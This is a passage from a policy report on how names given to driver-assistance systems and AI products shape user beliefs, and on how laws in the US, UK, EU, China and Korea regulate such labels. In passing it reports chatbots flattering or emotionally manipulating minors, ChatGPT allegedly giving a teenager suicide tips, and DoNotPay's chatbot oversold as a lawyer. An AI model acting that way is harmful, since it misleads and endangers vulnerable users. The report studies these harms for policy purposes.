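The institute's president, David Harkey, told CBS News that design and marketing may both add to users' misconceptions. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. The owners also differed. Torque News' *IIHS finds drivers misusing partially automated cars fully self driving* notes that most owners of cars with Super Cruise and Autopilot were men. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show how quickly a name's effect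 fades, but the name Super Cruise was clearly a poor guide to how its users would behave.

### One car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested two invented names for the same system. For this experiment, conducted for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American motoring association AAA, the researchers recruited 90 drivers who had never used partial automation. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" and half about "DriveAssist". Both names referred to Super Cruise, in a Cadillac whose logos the researchers had covered.

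The participants learned about the system from a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. All of the material was accurate and included the same safety information, but the AutonoDrive version emphasized the system's capabilities, while the DriveAssist version emphasized its limitations. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the DriveAssist booklet showed her with her hands on her lap near the wheel. The participants then answered questions, drove about 31 miles on a quiet highway with a researcher beside them, and answered many of the same questions afterward.

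Before the drive, 88 of the 90 correctly said that they would have to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would control the car in 7 of 18 situations, including some it couldn't handle, such as slowing down for a tollbooth. They were also more confident that it would prevent a crash in each of the eight situations where there was a risk of one, such as a deer walking towards the lane. And they were more willing to eat, drive faster than usual or hold a phone conversation while using it.

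| | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Knew before driving that the system needs visible lane lines | 76% | 96% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, soon after switching it on | 81% | 61% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all recorded segments | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all recorded segments | 70% | 54% |
| Knew after driving that it does not respond to cars at the sides | 44% | 84% |
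| Thought after driving that the name oversold the system | 42% | 11% |

The framing therefore changed behaviour as well as opinions, which few of the chatbot studies showed. Drivers who took their hands off the wheel showed confidence in the system, but this was not misuse, since Super Cruise allows it.

Evidence about dangerous behaviour is weaker. Near the halfway point of the drive, the system handed control back to the driver without notice. Singer and Jenness had decided to count any response slower than four seconds as inappropriate, and by that measure the two groups did not differ significantly. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% (eight or nine people) took longer than five seconds, against 6% (two people) in the other group. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's own summary, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), mentions the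 slow responses but not the result of the four-second test. The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, and some may have been waiting for that instruction.

Singer and Jenness expected the groups' beliefs to converge once people had driven the car. Beliefs about preventing crashes did converge, and the groups now differed significantly in only three of the eight situations. However, this was because the DriveAssist group had become more confident, not because the AutonoDrive group had become less so. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. The half-hour drive had been pleasant and had rarely tested the system's limits, so people seem to have taken it as evidence about situations they had never encountered.

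Earlier experiments that Singer and Jenness review suggest that using a system corrects false beliefs about failures that happen often enough for the driver to see them. Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people different descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. After three simulator trips over six weeks, the groups' beliefs had become more accurate. People whose description had left out the system's problems ended up trusting it least, which is a contrast effect. In a later study, 15 people drove the same route on real roads ten times and gradually forgot the limitations they had read about but never experienced. A rare failure may therefore go unnoticed for years and then cause a crash.

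The experiment can't show how much the names contributed, because the pictures, wording and narrator's tone of voice also differed. The AutonoDrive group's answers suggest that recognizing an exaggerated name gives limited protection against overestimating the system. More than two in five people in that group thought the name oversold the system, yet the group as a whole still overestimated it.

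### Germany and California

In October 2016 Germany's transport regulator, the KBA, wrote to Tesla asking it to stop using "Autopilot" in advertisements because the term was misleading, as DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016) reports. According to Electrek's *Tesla is being pressured by Germany and California DMV to change the* (2016), Tesla replied that it used the word as the aerospace industry had for decades, for a system that supports a human pilot who supervises it. That is a fair description of an aircraft autopilot, but pilots are trained to supervise one, and most car buyers have never used one. Teoh later found that nearly half of drivers thought the name meant they could take their hands off the wheel.

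A letter could not force Tesla to change the name, but in July 2020 a Munich court banned several of Tesla's advertising claims after a private competition watchdog sued (Spirit Legal, *Palo Alto, we have a problem*). Two years later, Tesla reportedly won the case after all (Loveday, 2022, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had more power because it licenses carmakers and dealers. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had used this marketing since May 2021. The department filed its accusations in November 2023, and a judge heard the case in July 2025.

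In December 2025 the California DMV adopted the judge's conclusion that both names were misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. The department instead gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the term in its Californian marketing and avoided the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

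In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Buyers who wanted similar help with steering now had a reason to pay $99 a month for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The order removed one misleading name, but it may have led more people to a product with a stronger one, qualified only by the word in brackets.

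### China and Britain

*Automated vehicles* (2025), from Britain's Department for Transport, describes China's faster response. In February 2025 China's industry ministry prohibited names and marketing that present driver assistance as autonomous driving. On 29 March three students died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been operating in its "Navigation on Autopilot" mode. On 16 April the ministry issued further guidance against advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving", "smart driving" and "intelligent driving". Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro", and other carmakers made similar changes.

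Britain chose to reserve certain words for cars that meet a legal standard, much as it already restricts the word "taxi" to licensed vehicles. Section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government list terms that businesses may use only for authorized self-driving vehicles. The list takes effect on 7 January 2027, as set out in Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). It contains eight terms:

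- "automated" and "autonomous", but only for a vehicle's overall capabilities, so "autonomous emergency braking" remains legal
- "automated driving", "autonomous driving" and "drive autonomously"
- "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving"

Breaking the rule can lead to an unlimited fine, two years in prison or both. A business has a defence if nobody could reasonably connect the term with automation, as in "self-drive van hire". But adding a caveat is no defence. The Department for Transport says a company would still commit an offence if it called an unauthorized car "self-driving" and added that it works "under human supervision". By that reasoning, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the wording California accepted, would be illegal in British advertising.

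Even a true statement can break the British rule. For example, a television advertisement for a car already on sale could not say that the maker had applied for authorization to let it drive itself. The department argues that viewers don't absorb every statement in an advertisement and may remember only that the car had something to do with self-driving. The results from AutonoDrive support this argument, since people who had received accurate information still formed exaggerated beliefs.

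The list leaves out "Autopilot" and other brand names. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, supported the British plan and argued that terms like "autopilot" had already misled drivers. But the Department for Transport thought a company might use such a name without misleading anyone, depending on the rest of its marketing. A separate offence, in section 79, therefore covers any commercial communication likely to confuse users about whether a car can drive itself. The fixed list gives companies certainty about a few words. The broader offence also covers new terms, but it leaves more room for argument about what "likely to confuse" means. The government will also keep the list under review, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

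### "Tesla Assisted Driving"

In October 2026 Tesla replaced "Full Self-Driving" with "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the driver must stay attentive and remains fully responsible. Tesla proposed the new name during talks with the minister in September. TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology in the UK* reports that the change also covers Britain.

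In return, the German ministry agreed to support Tesla's effort to get approval to sell the system throughout the European Union. This probably explains why Tesla gave up a valuable name after resisting similar requests for ten years. In the United States, where it did not need the same approval, Tesla kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) notes.

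Little else on the German website changed. Lambert found that Tesla still promised to take drivers "almost anywhere" under their supervision and still described the system as seven times safer than a human driver. Tesla adopted a name like the AAA Foundation's DriveAssist but kept much of the emphasis that the foundation's experiment paired with AutonoDrive. If the emphasis caused most of the difference in that experiment, the new name alone will do little to change what drivers expect.

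### Common names

Another approach is to give every company's system the same generic name. In a survey by AAA, 40% of 1,003 American drivers expected cars with systems named Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist, or similar, to be able to drive themselves, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. AAA called for standardized names that describe what a system does. Singer and Jenness use one such name, "active driving assistance", taken from a 2020 publication by AAA and other organizations. In *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (2018), Mehler, Reimer and colleagues from MIT and the consumer group Consumer Reports had already proposed a classification for consumers, because people were misjudging from names alone how much of the driving was their responsibility.

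Buyers can tell from a generic name which systems are similar, but the name can hide differences between them. When Singer and Jenness ran their experiment, Autopilot required the driver to steer occasionally, while Super Cruise checked the driver's gaze. Drivers who switched between the two would learn from a common name that they had to keep watching the road, but not whether they could let go of the wheel.

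Experts also disagree about the words. "Self-driving" is central to the British law, but the engineers' standard that defines the levels of automation rejects the term because its meaning depends on unstated assumptions (Streetsblog USA, *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, 2021). In technical usage, "driving automation" includes driver assistance but "automated driving" does not, a distinction few car buyers are likely to notice. ITS UK (2025), which represents the transport technology industry, supported protected terms but warned that they could add to the confusion if the government was not careful.

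### Did new names make driving safer?

No published study appears to compare driving behaviour or crashes before and after a company renamed its system. The British government relied mainly on surveys of what people believe. In 2018, 53% of British drivers thought they could already buy a car that could drive itself, and 52% thought so in 2022. These surveys show that many people were confused, but not that names caused the confusion. Repeating them after January 2027 would at least show whether the confusion had decreased.

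The recent name changes are poor tests of a name's effect because something else changed each time. Tesla withdrew the Autopilot product in North America when it gave up the name. In China, a widely reported fatal crash came between the two sets of rules, and sales staff began telling customers that they had to supervise the system. In Europe, Tesla agreed with Germany that the car would exceed speed limits by no more than 10%, which might prevent crashes whatever the system is called.

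Crashes are also too rare for researchers to detect a modest effect quickly. If a new name reduced crashes by 10%, and mileage was equal before and after the change, they would need about 1,500 crashes in the first period to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Carmakers could get an answer sooner by counting how often the car warns drivers to pay attention. They could assign the old and new names to different buyers at random, though a regulator that considered the old name dangerous would be unlikely to agree.

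The best evidence that descriptions can affect crashes comes from a German driving-simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, described by Singer and Jenness. The researchers gave some participants an introduction that encouraged trust in an automated car and gave others one that discouraged it. Participants encouraged to trust the car spent more time looking away from the road, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. But the simulated car was a Level 3 system, the introductions were much longer than a name, and participants were in no physical danger.

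Regulators did not have to wait for such evidence, because the legal question in California was whether the names misled people. A name can be misleading even if most drivers ignore it. Nobody has answered the separate question of whether a ban saves lives.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

British law can reserve the term "self-driving" because it can define it. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Regulators can specify the roads and weather, test the car and decide whether it passes. They could not test a chatbot for care in the same way, because "companion" can imply several kinds of care and a product may offer one without the others.

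General competence is just as hard to specify. Driving is a single complicated task, but people ask the same chatbot to correct a letter, explain a diagnosis and plan a holiday. It may correct the letter very well and explain the diagnosis badly. No test can establish that a product deserves the name "assistant" for everything its users might ask.

People should also rely on the two products differently. A driver using partial automation must keep watching on every trip. A chatbot's user needs to match their trust to how reliable each answer is, so a name that made people distrust everything would also lead them to reject correct answers. "Agent" is closer to the driving case in one respect, because a company can specify whether a person has to approve each action. But a user can approve every payment an agent makes without knowing whether it is paying the right people.

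## How current law treats AI product labels

No American state appears to reserve "companion", "assistant" or "agent" for products that pass a test, the way Britain reserves "self-driving". But a company can still face legal trouble over a label that misleads buyers or suggests a professional licence. Twelve states have passed statutes on companion chatbots since 2025, though most of these depend on what a chatbot does rather than what its maker calls it.

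### When a label is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deception in most industries. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or decide (FTC, 2016). The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

It is hard to decide what a category label claims. If reasonable buyers take "companion" to mean only that people feel cared for when they use the product, and they do, the word isn't misleading. A case against the word alone would be difficult, since even Chen and colleagues' companion film evidently did not convince most viewers that language models have a rich emotional life.

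The case might be stronger if the company sold the product mainly to children or people in distress. When a seller targets a particular group, the commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

### The "robot lawyer"

The FTC's case against DoNotPay shows how the test applies to a job title. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point for $36 every two months. It promised "ironclad" demand letters and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website also carried a quotation that compared the robot favourably with human lawyers. The site attributed the quotation to the Los Angeles Times, but it came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site that the newspaper hosts for young people.

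The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc.* describes a much simpler product. According to the complaint, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot invited further questions or concerns, but answered all of them with the same irrelevant message about account settings. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the customer's phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court.

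The first of the two charges concerned the comparison with a human lawyer. DoNotPay had implied that its technology applied the law to each customer's situation and used legal expertise to avoid problems such as missed deadlines. The commission alleged that these claims were false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence for them when it made them. Employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal features, and the company had not hired lawyers to test them.

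The last part of that charge matters for other AI products because a seller can break the law by giving its product an impressive title without checking whether the product can do what the title implies. The commission didn't need to measure how much worse the chatbot was than a lawyer.

The second charge concerned particular features. DoNotPay falsely claimed that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. It also advertised some documents, such as a residential lease, that were not available at the time.

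DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports, so no court ruled on them. The FTC's commissioners unanimously approved the final order in January 2025. It requires the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. According to the FTC, DoNotPay also may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim.

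The DoNotPay order leaves open whether a better product could live up to the claim. The company's advertisements dated mostly from 2023, and a company with a current model might have much better evidence. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) stresses that the case applied the same rules of honest business that every industry has to follow.

DoNotPay made explicit promises alongside the title "robot lawyer", and the Federal Trade Commission relied on those promises to show what customers would take the title to mean. The case therefore doesn't establish that a title can be deceptive by itself. A company that used the same title next to an accurate list of features would be harder to prosecute.

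### The complaint about Replika

In January 2025, three organizations asked the FTC to act against Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that their complaint alleges deceptive marketing, including faked testimonials, and a design that exploits vulnerable users to sell them upgrades.

This complaint has a different legal status from the one against DoNotPay, which the commission itself issued after an investigation. Anyone can send the commission a complaint about a company, and the commission does not appear to have published any finding on the allegations against Luka.

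In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka €5 million for inadequate age checks, processing emotional data without a sufficient legal basis, and failing to explain how it used people's data. None of these grounds concerns the word "companion". Mills describes the fine, the complaint and the settlements of five wrongful-death suits against another company, Character.AI, as together establishing legal liability, but only the fine rests on a finding that a company broke the law.

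States can also sue under their own consumer protection laws. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. No court has yet ruled on these allegations either.

### Professional titles

A company can break the rules on professional titles even if its product works well. States license lawyers, doctors and therapists, and generally forbid anyone else to practise these professions or claim to belong to them.

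DoNotPay came into conflict with these rules as well. The State Bar of California began investigating it in November 2021 for practising law without a licence. Two months later, its chief executive promised to stop calling the service the world's first robot lawyer. In June 2023 the bar sent a cease-and-desist notice, and the company said it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. The FTC still found the phrase on TikTok that August and in Apple's and Google's app stores that November.

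Ferguson supported the deception case but not the bar's case for enforcing licensing laws. He noted that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly against a program that gave accurate legal advice, or against one that offered something less and was honestly advertised. The argument for licensing is that clients often can't judge the quality of advice until it is too late, even if the seller has been honest.

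Many states now have rules for chatbots, mostly concerning mental health. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compares twelve companion statutes. Several prohibit companies from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental-health professional or claim to provide licensed care. At least eight states have similar restrictions in separate laws on mental-health chatbots: Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. Colorado's companion law extends the restriction to other professions, including dietitians and lawyers.

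Some of these rules cover what a chatbot claims to be, and others cover what it does. A New York law on chatbots for minors restricts output "stating or implying" that the chatbot has a "professional relationship" with the user. A California law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. If a chatbot that calls itself a study aid diagnoses a 14-year-old with depression, the company could be breaking the California law even if the chatbot never claimed to be a doctor.

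Another Californian law, AB 489, comes closer to regulating labels. Since January 2026 it has barred an AI product's advertising and functions from including terms that imply a licensed human is providing the health advice. The "AI nurse" that Landrum and colleagues tested would be a borderline case, because "nurse" suggests a licence but "AI" suggests that no human is involved.

Companies can try to avoid such laws by giving a chatbot a title that requires no licence, such as "coach". But where a law also covers claims to provide professional care, that title would not protect a company that advertised the chatbot as a replacement for therapy.

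Enforcement in 2026 has targeted deception as well as the use of titles. According to Mills, the Texas attorney general began investigating Character.AI in March over allegedly deceptive mental-health services aimed at children. Such an investigation depends on what users were led to believe, so a company could face one even in a state with no special law on AI therapists.

### What counts as a companion

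The twelve companion statutes all require companies that offer these chatbots to tell users, at least in some circumstances, that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for responding when someone mentions suicide or self-harm. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow, since legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

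The laws define the product differently. The texts of the first two are in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025).

| Law | Chatbots it covers | Most relevant exemption |
|---|---|---|
| California | Those that reply in a human-like way and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Chatbots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help |
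| New York | Those designed to simulate a lasting relationship, using three listed behaviours | Chatbots "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help |
| Colorado | Those that simulate human conversation and interaction by text, audio or video | Chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions |

New York's definition covers a chatbot only if it remembers earlier conversations or preferences, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. California's definition doesn't require any of these behaviours in particular, which makes it slightly broader, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out. Colorado's is broader still because it doesn't mention relationships or social needs. Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use the same wording.

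A definition based on how a product behaves can cover general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, which many people use for company even though nobody sells them mainly for that purpose.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires a company to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. In California, a company must tell adults this only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human. A product sold as an "AI companion" might therefore need no further notice in California, but its maker would have to keep repeating the notice in New York.

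California also lets people injured by a violation sue the company for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### New rules for minors

In September 2026 California added a second statute, Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). OpenAI, which presents ChatGPT mainly as an assistant, supported the law.

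Adam's Law keeps California's existing definition of a companion chatbot. From July 2027, companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. By default, children may chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot also may not, with some exceptions, use earlier conversations in later ones. A parent can change these settings. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

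Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, claiming a special relationship with the child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The law does not restrict the word "companion", but advertising a "companion" to teenagers could be hard to reconcile with the rule about emotional support.

New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. Eight concern the way a chatbot presents itself or relates to the user:

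- suggesting that it is human or alive, or has human emotions
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting output as its personal opinions, or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- raising the user's emotions unprompted
- using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
- deceiving minors about its mechanical and non-sentient nature
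- simulating companionship in any other way that the state's attorney general prohibits by regulation

The other four concern sexual material, content that promotes dangers such as self-harm or drug abuse, encouragement to keep secrets or avoid seeking help, and attempts to keep users engaged at the expense of safety.

A company may offer these features only to people it has determined to be adults through an approved age check. It can't rely on a user's word that they are over 18. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

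At the signing, Hochul promised that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. But the law also covers behaviour that is much more ordinary. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies technology policy, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a chatbot tells a 16-year-old, "I think your second paragraph is weak", that might count as a personal opinion. Companies will have to guess until the attorney general or a court clarifies the rule.

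### One chatbot under two names

A hypothetical example shows when the name makes a legal difference. A company sells a friendly, general-purpose chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. At first the company calls it an "assistant" and advertises it for office work. Later, without changing the software, the company calls it a "companion" and advertises it as someone to talk to.

California law probably treats the chatbot as a companion chatbot under either name. It can sustain a relationship, and people can talk to it about loneliness as well as work, so its use is not limited to productivity. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise concludes that purpose does not determine whether the definition covers a chatbot outside the exemptions.

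The name could still matter as evidence. The statute doesn't define "capable of meeting a user's social needs", so a company might dispute that its assistant qualifies. It would struggle to make that argument about a product it advertises as a companion.

New York's 2025 law defines an "AI companion" by three required behaviours, one of which is asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions. A chatbot that never asks them falls outside the definition, whatever its product label.

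Suppose instead that the chatbot does ask such questions, for example by greeting a user with "Are you still upset about Friday?", and meets the rest of the definition. It may still be exempt if the company calls it an assistant and markets it mainly for efficiency. If the company then markets the same software as a companion, the exemption no longer applies, and the company must start giving the notices and maintain a procedure for users who mention suicide.

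The exemption covers only chatbots that are both designed and marketed mainly for such purposes, so a company that built a chatbot for friendship could not avoid the law just by calling it an assistant. A court would probably also consider the advertisements, because "marketed" covers more than the label. A company that changed only the label on an office chatbot and kept advertising it for office work might therefore keep the exemption.

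Under New York's 2026 law, companies can't avoid restrictions meant to protect minors by changing a chatbot's label. The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. It exempts chatbots for efficiency, research and technical help only if they can't discuss anything else, so it covers a general-purpose chatbot under either label. Unless the company has established that a user is an adult, the chatbot can't bring up on Monday what the user confided on Friday.

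But the name could matter under this law if the chatbot uses it in conversation. "Hi, I'm your companion" arguably implies a personal relationship, which is one of the prohibited features. This rule wouldn't apply to the same words in an app store, because they aren't the chatbot's output.

Colorado's definition covers the chatbot under either name, since it simulates human conversation, unless the company can show that one of the exceptions applies.

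| Law | Sold as an "assistant" | Sold as a "companion" |
|---|---|---|
| California (2025 and 2026) | Probably covered | Covered |
| New York (2025), no unprompted emotional questions | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York (2025), all three behaviours | Exempt if also designed mainly for work | Covered |
| New York (2026), minors | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado (from 2027) | Probably covered | Probably covered |

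The general rule against deception applies to the chatbot under either name, but the new name changes which claims the company has to be able to support. The company needs evidence about time if it advertises an assistant that saves three hours a week, and evidence about loneliness if it advertises a companion that makes people less lonely. The rules on professional titles don't affect either name, because neither an assistant nor a companion needs a licence, but they would matter if the company called the chatbot a "therapist".

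### Disclosure in the European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Mills reports that the act's transparency rules are now in effect and that the European Commission has published guidelines on them.

The European Union's duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI applies to assistants and agents as well as companions. Jerry, the AI agent that some customers of Podium's clients mistook for a person, would probably fall outside California's companion statute because businesses use it only for customer service. But its users in the European Union would be entitled to know that it is an AI. The name "Jerry" makes this less obvious than "AI agent" does, so a company's choice of name could determine whether it needs a separate notice.

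Such a notice probably helps people like Jerry's callers most. It doesn't show whether a chatbot acts in the user's interest or gives good advice.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed more demanding rules for humanlike AI in December 2025. The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, so its scope too depended more on a product's behaviour than on its name. Companies would have to tell users that they were talking to an AI, remind them if they showed signs of becoming too dependent, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The regulator took comments until late January 2026, and the final rules may differ from the draft.

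## Whether names should be regulated or standardized

Most statutes on companion chatbots regulate what the product does rather than the use of the word "companion". Some researchers and regulators want rules for labels as well. Their proposals range from banning a few job titles to making sellers prove what their advertising implies.

### The case for rules on names

People see a product's name before any safeguard in the product can protect them. Von Felten and colleagues, who ran the computer-mouse experiment, note that the EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems, but the influence they measured began earlier, with the product description. They also suspect that people who know little about AI are worse at judging sellers' claims, though they did not test this.

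Buyers can't inspect an AI product before they buy it. Someone choosing an "AI analyst" can't see how it reaches its conclusions, and may not know enough about the subject to notice when those conclusions are wrong. The seller can also replace the underlying model overnight and keep the name.

Sellers gain from making a product sound competent. People were about twice as willing to try a travel bot when its description sounded competent as when it sounded humble. Suppose two companies sell the same program, one as a "drafting tool" and the other as an "AI lawyer". If the second gets most of the customers, the first has to choose between keeping an honest name and winning more sales. A rule that binds both companies would remove that choice, so honest sellers might welcome it.

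### Five kinds of rule

| Option | Who decides | What the company has to show | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law, case by case | A regulator or court, usually after the product is on sale | Evidence for what buyers would take the advertising to mean | Choose a name too vague to be false |
| Banned words | Legislators | Only that it doesn't use the word | Use a synonym |
| Reserved words | Legislators or a standards body set criteria, and a tester applies them | That the product meets the criteria | Add the least that qualifies, or use a word that isn't on the list |
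| A plain descriptor beside the brand name | A regulator or standards body sets the wording | That the descriptor matches how the product works | Hide it in small print, or satisfy it only on paper |
| Duties that depend on behaviour | Legislators write the duties, and a regulator checks | Tests or records of what the product does | Drop one behaviour that the definition requires |

### Deception law, case by case

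Regulators today mainly use existing laws to police AI products. American state attorneys general are applying laws on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

*Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, from Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's own regulator, explains how the existing advertising code applies to AI assistants and companions. It tells sellers to hold evidence for any objective claim. But the ASA might accept a vague promise of "productivity" as obvious exaggeration, as it did when a car insurer advertised that its policy "really solves your problems". The ASA recommends against implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, but says that whether an AI can offer companionship "may be a question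 better left to philosophers". In Britain, it is therefore much safer for a seller to call a product a "companion" than a "therapist".

South Korea's Fair Trade Commission proposed in June 2026 to require businesses to have proof of their claims about AI before they advertise, according to Korean lawyers writing for the legal publisher Chambers (2026). Businesses would normally have 15 days to produce the proof on request, and if they kept running the advertisement without doing so, the commission could order them to stop. Herald Business gives "made safer through AI technology" as an example of a claim that needs objective evidence.

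The Korean commission had already searched advertisements for home appliances and electronics between May and July 2025. It found 20 suspected cases of sellers using the label "AI" for products with little or no AI, according to MLex's *South Korean watchdog finds 20 suspect 'AI' ads, guidance coming next year* (2025). The sellers voluntarily corrected or deleted the advertisements. That fixed the problem quickly, but if the only consequence of using an inflated label is having to remove it, sellers have little reason to avoid one.

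Labels are getting easier to find, but it is still hard to decide what they claim. The ASA's monitoring system collects more than 3 million advertisements a month, and the ASA used about 16,000 from it for the *AI as a Marketing Term Report*. A company can prove that a fan contains AI, but it is unclear what the company would have to prove to call a product a "companion".

von Felten and colleagues suggest that consumer protection bodies could require independent benchmarks for AI claims. That would work well for "saves three hours a week". It would work less well for a name, because a benchmark measures the product and leaves open what buyers thought the name meant.

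### Banned and reserved words

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) proposes treating "therapist", "counselor" and "clinical-grade" as deceptive advertising, and banning or tightly restricting them, for systems that don't have to meet the corresponding professional standards. These words are the easiest to regulate because the professions already have legal standards, so regulators don't need to invent a test. But the rules would also be easy to evade, since the paper notes that many products describe themselves as "wellness" to escape strict regulation while still offering "therapeutic support".

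For "agent" somebody would have to write the criteria. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes three minimum requirements:

- The system's actions change its environment in lasting and observable ways.
- It pursues goals through several planned steps and adapts to what happens.
- It keeps track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

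A basic chatbot fails the criteria because it only turns input into output. Bent urges standards organizations and regulators to adopt more precise terms, but offers the criteria as a tool for researchers and does not propose enforcing them.

If the law used these criteria, an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner, which Bent gives as an example of an agent, would qualify, and buyers would learn very little from the word. Bent treats language models with access to tools as borderline, depending on how a company has built them. Leading chatbots now remember their users, search the web and run programs. If most of them meet the criteria, reserving "agent" for products that qualify would not help anyone choose between them.

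A certificate can also go out of date. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which considers certifying agents for other purposes, asks who should make claims about an agent, how anyone could verify them, and when to revoke a certificate. It adds that a claim about an agent's future behaviour may become less reliable the longer the agent operates. A regulator can retest a car on the same stretch of road after a software update, but may find it harder to repeat the original test conditions for an agent.

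### What the existing standards mean by "agent"

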